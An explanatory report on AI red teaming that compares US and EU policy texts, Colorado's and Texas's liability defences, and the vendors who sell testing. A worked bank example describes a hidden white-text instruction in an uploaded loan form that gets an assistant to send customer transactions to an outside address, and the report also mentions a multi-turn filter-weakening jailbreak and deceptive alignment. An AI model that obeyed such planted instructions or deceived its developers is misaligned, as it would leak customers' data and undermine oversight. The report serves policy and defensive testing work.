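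Some of NIST's advice would make an exercise more rigorous, such as recording the instructions red teamers receive and checking that the people who run an exercise did not help develop the same model. Following this advice would partly address the Defense Science Board's old worry about teams that guess what their sponsor wants. NIST also warned that jailbreaking a system may not systematically test its reliability.

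### Washington after the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. NIST's profile had never been binding, so companies could keep using it. Legislators in Colorado and Texas wrote red teaming into state laws that reward companies for testing, and other states have passed laws on frontier models.

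A later NIST publication, AI 700-2, defines red teaming differently, as testing whether an application "adheres to guardrails" when people attack it with prompts or put it under stress. Whoever writes the guardrails therefore chooses the harms. If an airline forbids its chatbot to recommend competitors, trying to make it recommend one would count as red teaming.

The federal government returned to testing frontier models with an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating such models before deployment. Companies may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Agencies will also develop classified benchmarks,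 which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says will measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order bars the use of this voluntary framework to create a mandatory licence.

This test covers only one kind of catastrophic misuse. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order a "rehash" of proposals that included the 2023 order. But the 2023 order also covered biological weapons and self-replication, and required companies to report. Classified benchmarks have the limits that Microsoft's testers described, but government experts with 30 days of access could also look for unforeseen dangers if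 they chose to.

### Europe's two sets of duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. Only the duties for these general-purpose models explicitly include adversarial testing.

*Article 55* of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to help with "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The term "red teaming" appears in *Annex XI* rather than in the article. The annex lists the technical documents a provider must keep, which include, "where applicable", a detailed description of measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". Red teaming is therefore one example of adversarial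 testing in European law, and a provider could choose another method. The Act's *Recital 114*, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that providers should evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market.

Systemic risk covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they come from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. A model that helps people make pathogens would fit, and one that discriminates against applicants at thousands of employers might too, because discrimination affects fundamental rights.

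The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which appeared in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must assess four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Misalignment, which NIST's profile had left out a year earlier, is one way this could happen, so signatories must now assess it to comply with the Code. The Code is the clearest example of regulation drawing attention to more than embarrassing output.

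Signing is voluntary. Under Article 55, a provider may use a code to show that it complies until European standards exist. A provider that does not rely on a code must show another adequate way of complying. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act, describes the codes' legal effect as limited. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company has met its obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also describes more routine parts of the Code, including a copyright chapter and a standard documentation form that signatories should keep for at least ten years.

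The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). They can also cover models the public never uses, because the Commission says that building a model into a company's own system can count as placing it on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. The earlier American voluntary commitments applied only to public releases.

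Article 15 belongs to the other set of duties, those for high-risk systems. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, summarises these duties as requiring such systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack. The article lists threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not explicitly require red teaming or adversarial testing, though a company would struggle to show that its system resists attacks without trying some. The article covers risks to a product and the people it affects, not weapons or loss of control.

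Companies do not have to meet Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. European lawmakers explained that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

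The same law gave red teaming a new role, checking compliance with a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must take account of foreseeable ways around them, which gives providers a strong reason to try jailbreaks. For child abuse material, the tests themselves could be a crime. The law's preamble therefore says the ban should not prevent legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation activities" that check whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence.

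### The texts compared

The table sorts the texts by the four families of risk. It includes a harm if the text links that harm to testing or sets a requirement that a company could hardly meet without testing.

| Text | Application security | Reputational and legal | Catastrophic misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments (2023) | Partly: effects of tool use | Bias and discrimination | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks | Partly: self-replication |
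| Executive Order 14110, definition (2023) | Vulnerabilities in general | Harmful or discriminatory output | Misuse in general | Undesirable behaviour in general |
| Executive Order 14110, interim reporting list (2023) | None | None | Biological weapons; software exploits | Partly: self-replication |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) | Prompt injection, data poisoning, copying of models | Bias, privacy, copyright, inaccurate output | Weapons; malicious code | None |
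| AI Act, Article 55 (2024) | Cybersecurity of the model, as a separate duty | Fundamental rights, if the harm can spread at scale | Public health, safety and security | Not named |
| Code of Practice, four required risks (2025) | None | None | Weapons; cyber offence; manipulation | Loss of control |
| AI Act, Article 15 (2024, postponed) | Attacks on the system or its data | Inaccurate output | None | None |
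| Digital Omnibus, new ban (2026) | None | Illegal sexual images | None | None |
| US order on frontier models (2026) | None | None | Cyberattacks | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. Manipulation could mean swaying an election or pressuring a single customer, and only the first is close to mass harm. The sexual images are in the reputational and legal column because they expose a company to liability, although the harm to victims is far worse than embarrassment.

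Texts for developers of the most powerful models cover misalignment, at least in part. NIST's profile and Article 15, which apply to many more kinds of company, do not mention it. Far more companies put a chatbot on a website than train a frontier model, so a typical company that consults this material will probably find instructions about bias, privacy and prompt injection. That would make red teaming for these risks more common even if no developer did less red teaming for weapons risks. In Europe, however, developers of the largest models must already do adversarial testing, while Article 15 will not bind anyone until the end of 2027.

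Naming a harm in a policy text doesn't determine how hard anyone must look for it. CSET warned regulators in 2023 that confusing red teaming with AI testing in general, without a common definition, would probably leave any requirement "wide open for interpretation". It wanted a definition that covered both safety and security. Executive Order 14110 included a definition, but it was too broad to remove much of the ambiguity.

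Feffer and colleagues found that the order's definition did not establish which risks red teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part, what resources they need or how they should report what they find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had acknowledged a "lack of clarity" about what counts as red teaming. Feffer and colleagues also analysed public comments that NIST had collected, and concluded that talk of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. They proposed questions for organisers to answer before an exercise, such as what level of risk is acceptable, and afterwards, such as who is responsible for fixing the problems.

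One developer might spend six months with biologists who try to extract the steps for making a pathogen, while another pays a contractor to send its model 500 insults over a weekend. Both could truthfully report that they had red-teamed their models under the 2023 definition. Annex XI at least requires a detailed description of what a developer did, so a European regulator could tell the two apart. A company that voluntarily follows NIST's profile has no duty to describe its testing to anyone.

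## What happens when a law rewards a company for red teaming?

Colorado and Texas passed laws that offer protection from liability to companies that find their own violations by red-teaming their AI systems, though neither law requires them to red-team. Lawyers call this protection an affirmative defence, meaning a fact that the defendant can prove to defeat or limit liability even though the violation occurred. Colorado repealed its version before any company could use it. The Texas version has been in force since the start of 2026.

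### Colorado's defence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as age, race, sex or disability.

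The defence had two conditions. First, a company had to discover and cure a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming", an internal review, or feedback it had encouraged from deployers or users. Second, it had to otherwise comply with both NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or with an equivalent framework. The second condition stopped a company from relying on one lucky discovery while neglecting other AI risks. As introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) already made the defence depend on both a recognised risk programme and measures to find and correct violations.

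Legislators left the definition of red teaming to NIST, and NIST's definition is broad enough that it can cover a search for biased output in which nobody plays an attacker. A company whose test fell outside the definition could probably have called it an internal review and claimed the same protection. The law therefore rewarded companies for finding violations, and red teaming was one of several accepted ways to find them.

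### Repeal before the first case

Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and in 2025 legislators postponed it to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the state from enforcing it. The US Justice Department then moved to join the case, which the National Law Review describes as the department's first intervention against a state AI law.

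Colorado's attorney general and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement. The resulting order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

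Polis signed that replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, after it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Its main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told KUNC that "everybody lost and everybody won" in *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

The new law has no red-teaming defence. Legislators also dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The duties that replace them start in January 2027 and don't require companies to test anything. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and,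 where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that he considers curable. The company gets this time regardless of how the violation was discovered, so red teaming gives it no additional benefit.

The repeal takes effect only in January 2027, so the old law remained on the books after its start date of 30 June 2026. But a company could use the defence only if the attorney general sued it. He had confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and the court order was still in place in October, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

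Another Colorado law may revive some demand for testing. From January 2027, companies that run chatbots must protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. They must also report every year to the attorney general, whose *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* notes that he can require figures on how well the safeguards work. Companies could get such figures by having testers pose as teenagers in distress. This would still be a test for harm to individual users, and for the company it would mostly be a matter of legal risk.

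### The Texas version

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it.

The clause on testing gives companies broader protection than Colorado's did. It does not require the company to cure the violation or to follow a risk framework. Substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, or a similar framework, is required only if the company found the violation through an internal review. Read literally, the clause would protect a company that found a violation and did nothing about it, though a court might well reject that reading.

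Other parts of the law do press companies to fix problems. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies where necessary. A company that doesn't faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

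Most of the law's bans on private companies depend on intent. A company may not build or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also may not develop a system for the sole purpose of producing child abuse images, or intentionally offer a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child. A disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough on its own to prove intent to discriminate.

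This makes the defence an odd fit for the violations it covers. Red teamers can show that a system gives women worse results than men, but testing outputs reveals little about whether anyone intended that, and a company that set out to discriminate already knows its own intent. The defence might help a large company whose managers learn from a test that one of their teams deliberately built in a discriminatory rule. It matters less for jailbreaks, because a separate clause already protects a company when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way.

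### A lender finds discrimination

Imagine an online company that makes car loans but is not a bank. (Many banks count as compliant under both the 2024 Colorado law and the Texas law if they meet certain banking rules.) The lender uses a general-purpose language model to read applications and recommend which to refuse. Its testers write 1,000 pairs of fictional applications. The applications in each pair have the same income, debts and payment history, but one contains details suggesting that the applicant is over 60. The model recommends refusing the older applicants far more often. The lender has already used the model on real customers, and its lawyers conclude that it has discriminated unlawfully.

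A biased result did not automatically violate Colorado's 2024 law, because the duty was one of reasonable care. A lender that had carried out its impact assessments and other duties would have started with a presumption in its favour. Suppose, though, that the law had come into operation and the attorney general had a good case that the lender had been careless. To use the defence, the lender would have had to prove three things:

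1. Its own testing led it to the violation. Dated test plans and results would help, whereas a discovery that began with a letter from the attorney general would not count.
2. It had cured the violation. The law did not define a cure. Changing the model would protect future applicants, but the lender would have a stronger case if it also reopened past refusals.
3. It otherwise complied with the NIST and ISO frameworks, or an equivalent.

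Separately, the lender would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering the discrimination.

A successful defence would have defeated the state's case against the lender. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty under the replacement law at $20,000 per violation, and the state planned to enforce the 2024 law through the same consumer protection statute. The total could have been large if each refused applicant counted as a violation. The defence would have worked only against the attorney general, so a refused applicant could still have sued under other anti-discrimination laws.

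Suppose the lender had instead spent the same money on a biologist, who found that the underlying model would explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. This discovery could be far more serious, but it would have earned the lender no protection, because the 2024 law did not prohibit a model from giving such help. The lender would probably also have had to leave the fix to the model's developer. A compliance officer choosing between the two tests would have had a clear legal reason to prefer the one for discrimination.

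In Texas, the attorney general would first have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, and the paired applications would not prove that by themselves, so the lender might never need the defence. Under Colorado's new law, the bias would not in itself be a violation, but the lender would still be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws. In such a case, the court would divide the fault between the lender and the model's developer. Test records could matter because they might show which of the two knew about the problem.

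### Did the reward change what companies tested?

A company that tests to earn one of these defences will look for what the law prohibits. In Colorado that meant discrimination, which is a reputational and legal risk. This is a reasonable prediction based on incentives, but Colorado's clause never took effect. At most, companies could have changed their testing in anticipation of it between May 2024 and May 2026.

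Advisers promoted the defence during that time. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon told clients about "strong safe harbors" in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished a post by the vendor Truyo under the headline *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Passes with Affirmative Defense Provision* (2024). Another vendor, CLS Security Labs, warned in *Colorado SB 24-205* that companies without monitoring would miss problems and lose the defence.

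CLS Security Labs also complained that most organisations were running standard benchmarks for harmful text, when the law called for tests of whether a model treats protected groups differently. The company was urging readers to shift their testing from one legal or reputational risk to another, and its comparison included neither weapons nor misalignment. All three advisers had services to sell, and their advice is not evidence of what their clients went on to test.

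The Colorado law also probably could not have displaced much testing for catastrophic risks. A car-loan company was never likely to do that kind of testing. If the prospect of a legal defence persuaded it to test for age bias, the likeliest result was an additional test. Displacement is more plausible at a company that develops general-purpose models and sells them to lenders, because the same team might have to choose between testing for bias and testing for catastrophic risks.

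The kind of red teaming a law encourages depends on what the law prohibits. If a state banned the release of models that give substantial help with biological weapons, and offered the same defence for red teaming, developers would have a legal reason to pay biologists to test their models.

### Honest searching and evidence in court

The best argument for such a defence is that testing is legally dangerous without one. A company that looks for discrimination may create a written record of its own violation, while a competitor that never looks can plead ignorance. The defence makes honest testing safer by protecting a company that fixes what it finds. Colorado's 2024 law also exempted self-testing from its definition of discrimination, so a company could run a biased model to study its bias without committing a new violation.

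Both states also tied the defence to an actual discovery. A company that commissioned a shallow test and found nothing could not use the defence in a later lawsuit, although the test might have helped a little in showing reasonable care. For example, a contractor's weekend of testing a model with insults would not protect a lender if the model turned away older applicants. This is an advantage over rules that only require a company to report that it red-teamed.

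The lender's findings could be used as evidence against it. To use Colorado's defence, it would have had to show its results to the attorney general, and a refused applicant suing separately could have asked a court to order the release of the same report. Legislators had dealt with part of this problem by making the risk policies and impact assessments that the attorney general could demand exempt from the state's open records law, and by providing that handing them over did not waive legal privilege. But these protections did not make an ordinary test report privileged.

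A cautious company might respond by having its lawyers commission the test or by leaving awkward questions out of its scope. Its engineers might also say less to the testers, as Duggan and Wood warned in 1999.

Some of these risks remain under the current laws. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics and any known limitations of its system. Colorado's replacement law will require developers to tell deployers about known risks, and the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require enough detail to give deployers "accurate expectations". A developer that tests thoroughly will therefore have more to disclose than one that barely tests. A company that knowingly violates Colorado's new law can also lose its 60 days to fix the problem, and an internal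 report may prove that it knew.

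## What does a company get when it buys AI red teaming?

Companies sell very different products as AI red teaming. Failure First, a small specialist, charges 150,000 Australian dollars for an advertised engagement of eight to twelve weeks in which people devise attacks by hand. Other sellers offer software that sends a few hundred prompts to a chatbot and grades the replies with little human involvement. Buyers of either kind usually get a report to show to someone else. Sellers' own pages are good evidence of what they offer, but weak evidence of how well the tests work or how many companies buy them.

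### Who sells it

IBM sells AI testing through X-Force Red, its team of hired hackers. *Evolving red teaming for AI environments*, by the team's head, Chris Thompson, describes four areas of work: applications built on generative AI, the platforms they run on, the pipelines that produce models, and the "safety and security" of the models themselves. Thompson thought companies were paying too little attention to applications and training environments, which are often close to their most valuable data. Intertek, a company better known for inspecting and certifying products, advertises a similar service in *Strengthen Trust and Security in Generative & Agentic AI*.

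Bug-bounty platforms such as HackerOne, through which companies pay outside hackers for the flaws they find, have also started offering AI red teaming. Audit firms such as Sensiba sell certifications that include adversarial testing.

Automated tools are the cheapest way to run many attacks. PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft, runs long attack conversations with a system, scores the replies and keeps a log. The Cloud Security Alliance found it weaker at tracking what an AI agent does over a long task. Microsoft also sells an automated service that uses a specially trained version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to help attack the customer's application.

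Large security companies have been buying AI security specialists. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI in 2025. Later in 2025, Check Point announced a deal to buy Lakera, and F5 announced one to buy CalypsoAI. A security company that buys a specialist can sell customers both the test and the filter that blocks what the test found, which gives it a reason to look for problems its own products can fix.

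### What six offers cover

The offers below range from a large consultancy's service to a certification scheme. Two serve particular buyers. Adversa AI has a service for insurance companies, and Promptfoo, an automated tool, has a scan based on the ISO/IEC 42001 standard.

The sixth is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC launched in July 2025 with a plan to sell a standard, audits and liability insurance together (Insurance Journal, 2025). AIUC attached the full list of the standard's requirements to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators.

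The table sorts each offer's headline categories by the four families of risk. A seller may test for more than it advertises, so a gap in the table does not prove that the seller never tests for that risk.

| Offer | Application security | Reputational and legal | Catastrophic misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM X-Force Red | Prompt injection, data poisoning, theft of models | Partly: "model safety" | Not a headline category | Not a headline category |
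| Intertek | Leaked data, unintended actions | Harmful output | Not a headline category | Not a headline category |
| Adversa AI, for insurers | Data extraction, poisoned models, inflated claims | False statements, reportable breaches of the rules | Not a headline category | Not a headline category |
| Promptfoo, for ISO 42001 | Security, robustness | Fairness, privacy, transparency | Unclear: may come under "Safety & Ethical Use" | Unclear: may come under human oversight |
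| Failure First | Hijacking of robots and agents | Not a headline category | Not a headline category | Partly: collusion between agents, "goal displacement" |
| AIUC-1 | Tests of attacks and tool use every three months | Outside tests of harmful, off-topic and false output every three months | Guardrails, with no outside test of their own | Partly: "deception", as a kind of harmful output |

All six offers cover application security, and at least five cover reputational or legal risk. Only AIUC-1 clearly mentions weapons. These six offers show what sellers expect buyers to care about, but not how the whole market divides its time.

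AIUC-1 is the most informative because it sets requirements as well as describing a service. Outside experts must test an agent at least every three months for output such as angry responses, offensive content, bias and risky advice. They must also test it for false statements and for straying off topic, for example into politics. A company must "implement or document guardrails" against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. AIUC's summary of the standard's external tests includes none for weapons or cyber misuse. A company could add weapons to the risks it defines for itself, which outsiders must test, but the standard doesn't require it to.

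AIUC-1 therefore requires evidence about rudeness more often than evidence about weapons. This is partly reasonable, because AIUC-1 certifies agents that companies have deployed, and a refund agent is far more likely to insult a customer than to help with a pathogen. Still, a buyer who sees "catastrophic misuse" on a certificate could easily assume that someone tested for it.

### The people who write the criteria

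Many sellers organise their work around documents from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides a test into four phases. Testers first examine the model itself for problems such as bias or weak defences. Second, they attack the guardrails and the documents the model searches for answers. Third, they test the rest of the system, including suppliers' components. Finally, they study how people and other agents interact with the AI, including whether employees rely on it too much.

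The key risks in OWASP's guide include prompt injection, bias, leaked data, false statements and attacks on agents. Weapons are not among them, but the guide refers readers to NIST's Generative AI Profile, which covers them.

OWASP's guide lists "alignment risks", but it describes the goal as "Ensuring AI outputs align with organizational values." Testing against those values could catch a chatbot that breaks company policy, but it would be little help in finding a model that deceives its developers. The guide also counts the model itself as a possible adversary. Someone who works on misalignment would take that to mean a model with aims of its own, whereas OWASP was mainly concerned with harmful or misleading responses.

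OWASP later published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* to help buyers recognise superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the warning signs, including stock jailbreaks that a vendor passes off as its own, promises of complete coverage, and scores that nobody can reproduce. A better vendor designs attacks for the customer's system, has people check the serious findings, and tests what an agent does as well as what it writes.

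The worst flaw in an AI system may have nothing to do with prompts. According to the consultancy Milliman, an autonomous AI agent broke into the internal AI platform of McKinsey, another consultancy, in February 2026. The attack took less than two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. The agent used SQL injection, which inserts database commands into an ordinary input field and is one of the oldest attacks on websites. A tester who only typed jailbreaks into McKinsey's chatbot would probably have missed the flaw.

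Some of the people who help write OWASP's documents also sell red teaming. NeuralTrust (2026) announced that it had contributed to OWASP's new red teaming manual and that an appendix features its own jailbreak technique. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026), published in April, maps red teaming products. Modalavalasa (2026) wrote *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update* as both an active contributor to the OWASP project and an employee of Straiker, a vendor on that map. Sellers have practical experience that OWASP needs, but they also benefit when a neutral body recommends the kind of work they sell.

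International standards are less advanced. In April 2025 ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, which is meant to cover definitions, choice of risks and methods. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists it as a project rather than a finished document. A buyer should therefore be wary of any certificate of compliance with "the ISO standard for red teaming". A draft guideline by hollobit argues that no existing standard covers the whole process for newer risks such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it has other aims.

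### A bank hires a red team

Suppose a bank has built an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their transactions and reads documents they upload. It runs on another company's model. Before launch, the bank hires a security firm to attack it.

The two sides begin with the scope. The firm may use test accounts, but it may not touch the live payment system. The bank's security, legal and risk teams choose eight categories:

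- instructions hidden in uploaded documents
- leaks of other customers' data
- unauthorised changes to an account
- help with fraud
- invented fees and interest rates
- discriminatory answers
- offensive language
- advice the assistant should not give, such as which shares to buy

The people at the meeting choose the scope roughly as OWASP recommends, starting with the most business-critical systems or those that handle sensitive data, and don't suggest hiring a biologist.

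Next, the testers study the assistant. They may be able to guess which family of models it uses from the way it refuses requests, a technique mentioned in NeuralTrust's summary of the OWASP manual. They prepare 50 prompts in each category. Some come from a library, another AI model writes variations, and a person writes the rest after reading the bank's terms and conditions. A careful tester also holds longer conversations with the assistant. One NeuralTrust technique, for example, prompts a model to refer back to its own earlier answers until its safety filters weaken.

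The prompts have to suit the product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari illustrated this with a bank's chatbot in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). If most prompts have nothing to do with banking, the attack success rate reveals little about how safe the chatbot is in use, and comparing that rate with another product's is misleading. They suggested calculating separate rates for relevant and irrelevant prompts. They also warned that the rate describes a single session and may not be reproducible for an auditor, because the same prompt can get a different answer the next time.

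A grader then decides which replies failed. Microsoft defines a similar measure, the defect rate, as the share of test cases above a chosen severity level. Raising that level from "mildly offensive" to "very offensive" would lower the defect rate without any change to the assistant. The grader can also make mistakes. If it catches 80% of real failures and raises no false alarms, six recorded failures would suggest seven or eight real ones.

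Finally, the firm writes its report. A good report shows how to reproduce each failure, explains what an attacker could gain, recommends a fix and states what the team did not test. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends setting the minimum coverage in advance and reporting every threat category left out, because "coverage gaps are findings". If the firm followed this advice, the bank's report would list weapons and misalignment as untested, and a reader could judge whether that mattered.

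### What a 98.5% pass rate hides

The assistant fails 6 of the 400 prompts. The first page of the report gives a pass rate of 98.5%, which sounds reassuring.

All six failures, however, involve instructions hidden in uploaded documents. A loan form contains a line in white text instructing the assistant to send the customer's recent transactions to an outside address, and the assistant does so. It failed 6 of the 50 prompts in that category, or 12%. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

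The overall pass rate depends on how many easy categories the report includes. If the firm had added four more categories of 50 prompts and the assistant had passed them all, the rate would have risen to 99%, but the assistant would be just as vulnerable. The average also gives a leaked bank statement the same weight as a rude word.

The other seven categories had no failures, but 50 prompts can't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of 50 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so an assistant that fails nearly 6% of such prompts would still pass all 50 about one time in 20. The usual shortcut for estimating this rate is to divide three by the number of prompts, which here gives 6%.

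To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the firm would need to run 299 prompts in a category with no failures. Testing all eight categories this way would take 2,392 prompts instead of 400.

Even these figures apply only to prompts like those tested. Fifty rewordings of one trick are closer to a single test than to 50. A real attacker can also keep trying new tricks. If each one has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 50 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

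The bank's engineers could also add a filter that recognises the six successful documents but leaves the underlying weakness in place. If the firm then reran the original 400 prompts, it would report a perfect score, even though a seventh document with slightly different wording would still work. A fair retest would include new attacks of the same kind.

### From a report to a compliance pack

The bank now has a technical report, but its auditor, insurer and business customers each want evidence in their own format. The seller can reuse the results by mapping them to the framework each one follows.

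The hidden instructions count as prompt injection under OWASP's list and as a security risk under NIST's profile. They also fit the security domain in Promptfoo's ISO 42001 scan and bear on resistance to cyberattack under the EU's AI Act. A company can therefore cite one group of 50 prompts under all four, which saves work but doesn't provide four times as much evidence.

The result is a compliance pack, which for the bank might contain:

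- a summary for the board, with the 98.5% on its first page
- the full test report
- a table linking each category to the frameworks
- a record of what the bank fixed and when the firm retested it

Promptfoo advertises one such product, a "report card" that maps an AI system's compliance with ISO 42001. This mapping is limited because ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for what. The bank's 400 prompts could give an auditor useful evidence about the assistant, but they cannot show whether anyone at the bank reads incident reports.

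Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* uses "compliance pack" differently, to mean a set of rules that detects and blocks requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Installing this guardrail would partly meet AIUC-1's requirements on catastrophic misuse, but someone would still have to test whether it works.

AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that certification "should not be treated as synonymous with assurance", because meeting a list of criteria doesn't show that the controls on a particular system work. It also acknowledged that relying on a few testing providers or methods could give many companies the same false confidence. AIUC disclosed that it has a commercial interest. Accredited outside auditors check a company's controls, but AIUC does the recurring technical tests, issues the certificate and offers the insurance. Selling certificates gives it a reason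 to keep its customers happy, although an insurer that pays for failures also has a good reason to test honestly.

### Who asks for the evidence?

Some contracts already make legal protection depend on testing. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI services produce. For services whose safety settings customers can configure, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets several conditions for this protection, including that the customer has tested its product for output that reproduces other people's work and has dealt with any significant problem. The customer must keep the test report and give it to Microsoft if there is a claim. If the bank's assistant copied a newspaper article, the bank would need this report, because none of the eight categories in its other report covers copyright.

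Some certification and audit schemes mention red teaming as one option among several. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, requires security assessments of AI systems at least once a year and gives "AI red teaming, penetration testing" as examples. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. In both cases a conventional penetration test might be enough.

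Buyers' questionnaires vary more. GLACIS, a vendor that publishes a questionnaire for companies to send to their AI suppliers, presents AI red teaming as the counterpart of penetration testing in a traditional security review. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing threat information, has a questionnaire for suppliers of generative AI that covers seven areas, including data privacy and information security. None of these areas is named after red teaming, although a bank could ask about it under several. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* tells companies to expect questions about AI risk from boards, customers and procurement teams, but Mindgard sells testing and benefits if readers believe this.

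Sellers make their boldest promises about insurance. Adversa AI says red teaming "turns a controls list into coverage" because insurers will offer better terms to a company with test results than to one that only lists its safeguards. Compliance Hub went further, writing that in 2026 insurers were introducing "AI Security Riders", which make cover depend on documented evidence of measures such as red teaming.

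Other accounts describe a less settled market. IT Brew (December 2025) quoted a report by the Geneva Association, a group of global insurers, which found that the industry was still testing its procedures for checking AI risks. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Security Risks Challenge Cyber Insurers* reports that many insurers are not yet ready to demand and review evidence of AI agents' security. The law firm Bowmans sees growing demands for evidence, but its examples are governance, monitoring, human oversight and the management of AI suppliers. Even Check Point, writing in Intelligent Insurer, complained that many insurers check only a fraction of the safeguards it recommends. Its campaign for red teaming as a condition of cover suggests that the requirement is not yet common.

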